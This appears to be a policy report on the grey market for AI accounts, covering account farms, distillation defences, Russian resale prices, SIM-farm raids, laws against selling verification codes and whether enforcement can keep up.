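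Hardware keys can reduce the supply of stolen accounts, even if they do little to stop account farms from opening their own. OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) describes optional protections for people at greater risk of attack, and OpenAI requires a key for individual members of Trusted Access for Cyber.

Gradual access can apply to features as well as spending. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* reports that Anthropic stopped API accounts opened since 31 August 2026 from changing certain earlier parts of a conversation with Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. With Sonnet 5.5, only the organisation that made a request can reuse the record of Claude's reasoning. Controlling many accounts is therefore less useful, because an operator can't move the records between organisations.

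Finding links between accounts also raises the cost of each one. Suppose a company catches 2% of farmed accounts each week. If it bans only those accounts, an operator loses an average of 2% of its accounts a week. If catching any account in a group of 20 lets the company find and ban the rest, the group's chance of surviving the week is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so the operator loses an average of about a third of its accounts a week. This assumes that the company catches accounts independently and finds every link, so the real effect would be smaller.

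### Anthropic's October 2026 results

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that the amount of data distillers were collecting has fallen by around 90–99% since the company introduced new defences. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports the same fall, measured by the number of reasoning tokens extracted.

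This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how well Anthropic finds linked accounts. The company also restricted access to Claude's reasoning, blocked suspicious requests and banned accounts during the same period, and any of these could have caused most of the fall. The figure excludes ordinary answers, which can be useful for training. Anthropic can measure only the distillation it detects on its own platform, and some distillers may have moved to other models.

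Faster bans could explain part of the improvement. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that Anthropic banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after a campaign began. At the peak rate in the Alibaba campaign, an account would complete about 70 exchanges in two hours, compared with 25,500 in a month. A $10 identity check would therefore add about 14 cents to each exchange if the account lasted two hours, compared with about 0.04 cents if it lasted a month.

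Anthropic's defences also cost honest customers and the company money. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests, even when they were legitimate, and it says it has given up trillions of tokens of paid traffic. It doesn't know how long the defences will keep working.

### OpenAI's tightening and Russian resale prices

The clearest reported effect on market prices comes from Russia, where OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT. www1.ru's *The Game is Over* (May 2026) reported that resellers' prices for ChatGPT Plus and Team subscriptions had risen several times over within weeks, and that mass resale had almost stopped. Roman Adamenko, who advises businesses on using AI, said OpenAI had begun to look more closely at devices, unusual sessions, company domains, payment cards and locations.

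Before the change, a reseller could buy a Team subscription with five places for $150 and sell each place for $45–50, for a profit of $75–100 a month, according to iGuides' *Жителям РФ полностью перекрыли доступ к платной подписке ChatGPT*. Resellers also put $20 into an API account, created five keys and sold each for $7. They made a profit of $15, and the five customers had only $20 of usage to share.

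www1.ru describes resold access as often much cheaper than the official price, but the reseller charged $45 for a place it had bought for $30. Customers may have been comparing the place with a different subscription, or discounts may have varied between sellers. It is hard to say how much prices rose without knowing which product each price refers to.

The evidence is also less extensive than the number of articles suggests, because www1.ru, iGuides and Rambler's *OpenAI усилила защиту ChatGPT и ударила по серому рынку аккаунтов в России* all rely on the Telegram channel Baza. None gives a series of prices before and after the change. Adamenko's explanation is plausible, but he wasn't speaking for OpenAI, and the reports don't rule out other causes, such as payment problems or higher demand after Anthropic blocked Russian users that month.

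The reports are reasonable evidence that some resellers suffered a serious disruption at about the time OpenAI tightened its checks, but weak evidence of how much prices rose or how long the increase lasted. Google's 2014 study, which tracked many sellers' prices over time, provided much stronger evidence.

Later estimates suggest that unofficial access to AI kept growing in Russia. Vedomosti's *Серый доступ к зарубежным ИИ-моделям оценили в 100–150 млн рублей в месяц* (2026) reported that almost no sole traders sold Russian businesses access through Chinese proxies at the end of 2025. By August 2026 there were about 50, with combined sales of 100–150 million roubles (roughly $1.3–1.9 million) a month. CNews' *Российский бизнес тратит 100-150 миллионов в месяц на «серый» доступ* (2026) adds that sales could double by the end of the year.

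The estimate comes from GPTunneL, a company that sells access to foreign models and competes with these traders, so it has a reason to draw attention to them. It also may not be able to measure their sales accurately. But even if the figure is too high, the growth makes it doubtful that OpenAI's tightening reduced unofficial access overall.

Baza and GPTunneL may be describing different parts of the market. Baza reported on resold ChatGPT subscriptions and API keys, while GPTunneL counted traders who sold businesses access through Chinese proxies. Some customers may have switched from one to the other. CNews reports that the proxy sellers charged about the official price or less, so access through them doesn't seem to have become scarce. However, some sold cheaper models under the names of Claude or GPT.

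Something similar may have happened after Anthropic blocked many Russian users in October. UA.News' *Russian businesses are spending millions on underground access to ChatGPT and Claude* reports that more of them then turned to intermediaries. If so, the bans made it harder for people to hold their own accounts but also brought the relays new customers.

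## Police, telecom and legal action against sellers

Banning farmed accounts doesn't stop their suppliers from selling more, so police and governments have also gone after the suppliers. In October 2025, Latvian police shut down a SIM farm linked to about 50 million online accounts. SMS-Activate, a large seller of verification codes, closed less than three months later. Nobody seems to have measured how either event affected the price or supply of codes.

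### The Latvian SIM farm

The Latvian raid, on 10 October 2025, was part of an international operation called SIMCARTEL. According to the State Police of Latvia's *Starptautiskā operācijā “SIMcartel” Valsts policija likvidē IT infrastruktūru*, officers seized 1,200 SIM boxes (devices that run SIM cards), 40,000 SIM cards and five servers, and took over two websites. The business rented out numbers from more than 80 countries, which customers could use to register with more than 160 online services.

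Latvia, Austria and Estonia worked together, with help from the EU's police and judicial agencies. Eurojust's *Decisive action against various online scams in Austria and Latvia* (2025) reports seven arrests and 26 searches. Police linked five of those arrested, all Latvians, to the platform.

The figure of 50 million accounts is an estimate from the investigation. Europol, quoted by SecurityWeek, gave a figure of more than 49 million, but the agencies worked on the same case, so their figures probably come from the same source. Neither the Latvian police nor Eurojust explains how the estimate was made or mentions AI accounts.

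If the estimate is right, the business created 1,250 accounts for every card that police seized. If those accounts were spread evenly over 160 services, each card was used for about eight accounts per service. Many companies allow fewer, so the business had probably replaced its cards several times.

Police identified about 3,200 victims in Austria and Latvia, who lost nearly €5 million. That is about 10 cents for each account created. Many victims may never have come forward, and some customers probably wanted accounts for spam or sign-up offers rather than fraud.

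The SIM cards may have been cheap to replace. At the 2014 bulk prices that Maleki and colleagues use, 40,000 cards would cost between $5,600 and $16,800, though current prices may be higher and the SIM boxes would cost extra. The arrests, the loss of the websites and the seizure of about €700,000 in bank deposits and cryptocurrency probably hurt the business more than losing the cards did.

The Latvian police opened the case under laws on the misuse of payment data, money laundering, and tampering with the data that identifies phones and similar equipment. The offences they listed don't include renting out a number to receive a code, so prosecutors may find it harder to act against a code seller they can't connect to another crime.

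### The New York seizure

In September 2025, the U.S. Secret Service (2025) announced that it had found more than 300 SIM servers and 100,000 SIM cards around New York. There may have been as many as 300,000 cards, according to Wireless Estimator's *Cellular coup stopped*. The agency linked the equipment to anonymous threats against senior US officials and warned that it could disable mobile phone towers. *How a SIM farm threatens telecom networks*, by Chen and Walker for the Associated Press, reported that the agency had made no arrests.

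404 Media's *The SIM Farm Hardware Seized by the Secret Service* points out that such equipment could easily receive verification codes, a use the Secret Service didn't mention. Large ticket scalpers open hundreds or thousands of Ticketmaster accounts, each with its own phone number, and some pay other companies to keep the numbers online and forward the codes. The Secret Service's material showed large numbers of SIM cards from a low-cost carrier that scalpers also use.

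This makes it plausible that the New York equipment was connected to bulk accounts but doesn't show that it supplied any. Commsrisk, a site about telecom risks, called several of the Secret Service's claims "very odd" and complained that few people were discussing how to prevent similar operations. The New York seizure involved at least two and a half times as many cards as the Latvian raid, but it may have had no effect on the market for codes.

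### SMS-Activate and the effect on prices

SMS-Activate, a Russian code seller, stopped working on 29 December 2025 without warning its customers, according to a competing code seller's blog (2026). The blog, which has no inside information, suggests that the company had trouble taking payments, finding enough SIM cards and dealing with regulators. No police force has announced a seizure.

The blog describes SMS-Activate as the market's largest supplier, with 10 to 15 million visits a month in 2023. That is hard to reconcile with the Cambridge index (COTSI), whose figures for spring 2023 add up to about 12 million visits a month for all 17 sellers it identified. SMS-Activate was probably large, but the blog's author was trying to attract its former customers and so had a reason to exaggerate how large it had been.

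The blog reports that after the closure, prices stayed roughly flat or rose slightly, and popular codes were sometimes out of stock during the first half of 2026. It estimates that five to eight significant new sellers entered the market, compared with one or two in a normal year. If that is right, losing a major supplier did not disrupt the market much. But the blog does not list prices over time, and its author also sells codes.

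The Cambridge index could provide a much better answer, but the published study ended before the raids and the closure. The researchers don't seem to have published an analysis of the period afterward.

Anyone who tries will have to allow for a gap in the data. Particle.news' *Cambridge Index Reveals Pennies‑Per‑Number SMS Market Enabling Fake Accounts* lists SMS-Activate as one of the four sellers that supplied the index's prices. If a large, cheap seller closes, the stock-weighted average can jump even if the other sellers change nothing. In the earlier example of a large seller charging 10 cents and a small one charging 50, the average would rise from 14 cents to 50 if the large seller closed. Researchers could avoid this by tracking only the sellers that stayed open.

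### Laws against selling codes and running SIM farms

Russia made the trade itself a crime by adding two articles to its criminal code in July 2025. One covers transferring phone numbers unlawfully, and the other covers transferring the information needed to register or sign in to an account. Caucasian Knot's *Two Dagestani residents are under investigation for selling MAX accounts* reports that organisers face up to three years in prison and participants up to two.

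The first cases were small. Investigators accuse two men in Dagestan of acquiring more than 400 numbers and using them to open accounts on the state-run messaging app MAX and the social network VKontakte. They allegedly earned a little over $600, or about $1.50 per number. One of the first cases to reach a court involved a teenager in Astrakhan.

The law did affect larger sellers. The University of Cambridge found that by September 2025 code sellers had stopped offering Russian numbers but still offered numbers from other countries. This is the clearest sign so far that a law can remove part of the supply. But the loss of Russian numbers would have made little difference to AI accounts, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't serve Russia and Anthropic refuses numbers from unsupported countries.

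The UK has decided to ban SIM farms. The University of Cambridge dates the law to April 2025 and calls it the first in Europe, but in December 2025 the university described it as not yet in effect. Its researchers suggest using the index to track what happens once the ban takes effect.

A British ban could make it riskier to run a SIM farm in Britain without making British numbers much scarcer, because SIM cards can receive texts abroad. The Latvian farm held cards from many countries. If the ban reduces the supply of British numbers, their price should rise relative to that of numbers from similar countries, but it may hardly change if farms move the cards abroad.

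### How SIM registration could raise prices

SIM registration laws require buyers to show proof of identity, so a farm has to find people willing to register cards for it, get cards that someone else has already registered, or bribe or deceive a shop. Some countries also limit how many cards one person can hold. Russia allows 20 for citizens and 10 for foreigners, according to www1.ru (2026).

The table shows how such a limit would affect a farm with 40,000 cards, as many as police found in Latvia. It assumes that the farm pays each person $3 to register as many cards as the law allows. Brokers in Indonesia paid about the same amount in total for one completed Claude account. The last column assumes that each card verifies three accounts at a single AI company.

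| Limit per person | People needed | Added cost per card | Added cost per AI account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cards | 2,000 | $0.15 | $0.05 |
| 10 cards | 4,000 | $0.30 | $0.10 |
| 1 card | 40,000 | $3.00 | $1.00 |

Even a limit of one card adds only a dollar per account, and less if the farm also sells codes for other companies. With 160 codes per card, a $3 fee adds about 2 cents to each. Such fees are far too small to explain Japan's average price of $4.93 per code. If registration helps raise the price there, it probably does so by making it hard to find people willing to register cards, or by making them afraid of the consequences.

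SIM registration can be hard to enforce. In Russia, mobile operators blocked 18.45 million SIM cards in 2025 at the request of the communications regulator, 76% more than in 2024. Many of these cards may have had no connection to SIM farms, because the reasons for blocking included unreliable subscriber data and missing biometric records for foreigners. The industry attributed part of the increase to a large audit of subscriber records, and analysts expected fewer blocks in 2026.

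Sellers were still operating at the end of that year. Red Hot Cyber's *Anonymity for Sale* (2025) describes a study of Moscow's electronics markets, which found that stricter registration had not significantly weakened dealers in anonymous numbers. Konstantin Larin, of the security firm Bastion, expects sellers to use nominal owners more as controls tighten (UNITED24 Media, *Russia Deactivates 18 Million SIM Cards as Mobile Control Measures Tighten*). These owners would play the same role as the stand-ins who pass selfie checks. Infected phones are another way around the rules.

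People who can't show the right document, such as some refugees, migrants and homeless people, are the most likely to lose access. Without a SIM card in their own name, they may be unable to pass an AI company's phone check, even if the company never asks for a passport. They can borrow a number, but it may already have been used for the maximum number of accounts, and they could lose their account if the number's owner takes it back.

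Foreign visitors with valid passports can have trouble too. *Cooling-off period*, a post by a travel company, estimates that getting a Russian SIM card takes them about seven days, which may be as long as their trip. Guides used to buy cards for tour groups, but the limit of 20 per person now makes that difficult. Public Wi-Fi is hard to use instead, because its operators must identify users by phone number or passport. Strict registration can therefore lead honest people to buy from the dealers it is meant to shut down.

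### Action against account resellers

A Lawfare article on China's open-source AI lists three ways the US government can punish account resellers: the Entity List, economic sanctions and criminal prosecution under export control law. Feldman, Ibrahim Dagher and Kevin Xiao consider the resale of American models to China illegal and argue that the US government has the tools to act against the sellers.

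Putting a relay on the Entity List may not prevent it from using a model, because the Commerce Department doesn't treat API requests as controlled items. Sanctions work best against a named business with assets or customers that the United States can reach, but most known relays hide who owns them. Prosecutors can indict a seller, but one who stays in China is unlikely to stand trial in America.

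Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, also thinks existing law is sufficient. He would use it against Chinese AI labs that commit fraud on an industrial scale, but not against distillation itself. He argues that a ban on distillation would be unenforceable because all AI labs use it and any legitimate customer can turn a model's answers into training data. His approach has a practical advantage, because investigators can document thousands of accounts opened under false names more easily than they can prove what went into training a model.

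The government has been cautious about using these powers. In July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese labs that had built their models on "theft". A month earlier, the Commerce Department had been preparing to add more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to the Entity List. The administration held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, according to Uren.

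Reselling AI access can involve misconduct, but only some of it is clearly criminal. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* lists credit card theft and unauthorised ways around China's internet controls among the possible crimes. Other parts of the trade may only break an AI company's terms of service. A relay that pays for a subscription with its own card and divides it among 20 customers is breaking its contract with Anthropic, but police may see no reason to get involved. The same relay could be committing fraud if it secretly gives those customers a cheaper model.

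Chinese firms can also get some access lawfully. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* gives the example of a restricted Chinese company with a subsidiary in Singapore. US export law doesn't stop the subsidiary from buying AI services, and OpenAI and Google have reportedly supplied Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. OpenAI suspended API users affiliated with Alibaba in June 2026 over suspected distillation, but that was OpenAI's own decision. Anthropic's ownership rule would exclude all three subsidiaries, so they have more reason to look for a reseller.

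The Chinese authorities are best placed to stop the trade, since many sellers, customers and payment services are in China. Qian doesn't think the government is especially motivated to cut developers off from American models. She found Claude for sale on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, despite supposed censorship by the platform and the government. The resellers in the Haidian office building don't seem to be hiding either, since another occupant could count them for The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*.

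Other countries can each pursue only part of a case. A Chinese broker may pay an Indonesian to open an account with an American company, then sell the account to a relay whose server is in Singapore. The editor's introduction to Cheng's investigation calls this a "cross-border legal vacuum". Indonesian police could still act against local recruiters, as they have against a seller of WhatsApp accounts, but the buyers and most of the profit would be outside Indonesia.

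### Whether enforcement can keep up

Uren expects American attempts to disrupt the market to have a "limited impact", because too many people pay for access and sellers will adapt to any restriction short of a complete ban. He thinks the export controls of June 2026 probably would have stopped Chinese distillation of the two Anthropic models, but only because they stopped almost everyone from using the models. He considers direct action against particular companies more promising. Alibaba, for instance, has much more to lose than a small relay, because its shares are listed in New York and it does business in the United States.

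Uren is more optimistic about police action against botnets, the networks of hacked devices that Chinese hackers use to hide their activity. He thinks botnets are vulnerable to frequent takedowns because their operators have to keep maintaining and replacing them. SIM farms have a similar weakness because they need premises, equipment and a steady supply of SIM cards. They may also share suppliers. The security firm Infrawatch linked one control panel, developed by a group in Belarus, to 94 SIM farms in 17 countries. Acting against the developer might disrupt more farms than raiding one of them, at least until the farms found other software.

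How much a takedown achieves depends on how quickly competitors replace what it removes. If the raids don't overlap, the average share of supply missing over a year is roughly

raids per year × share removed by each × years until competitors replace it.

If each raid on a SIM farm removed 5% of the supply of codes and competitors took two months to replace it, one raid a year would reduce average supply by less than 1%, and monthly raids would reduce it by 10%. Qian thinks a closed relay can be replaced within hours. Even if replacement took a full day, monthly raids that each removed 5% of relay capacity would reduce average capacity by less than 0.2%. Police therefore have more to gain from raiding SIM farms than from closing relays, although no police force has yet raided SIM farms often enough to show how regular raids would affect prices.
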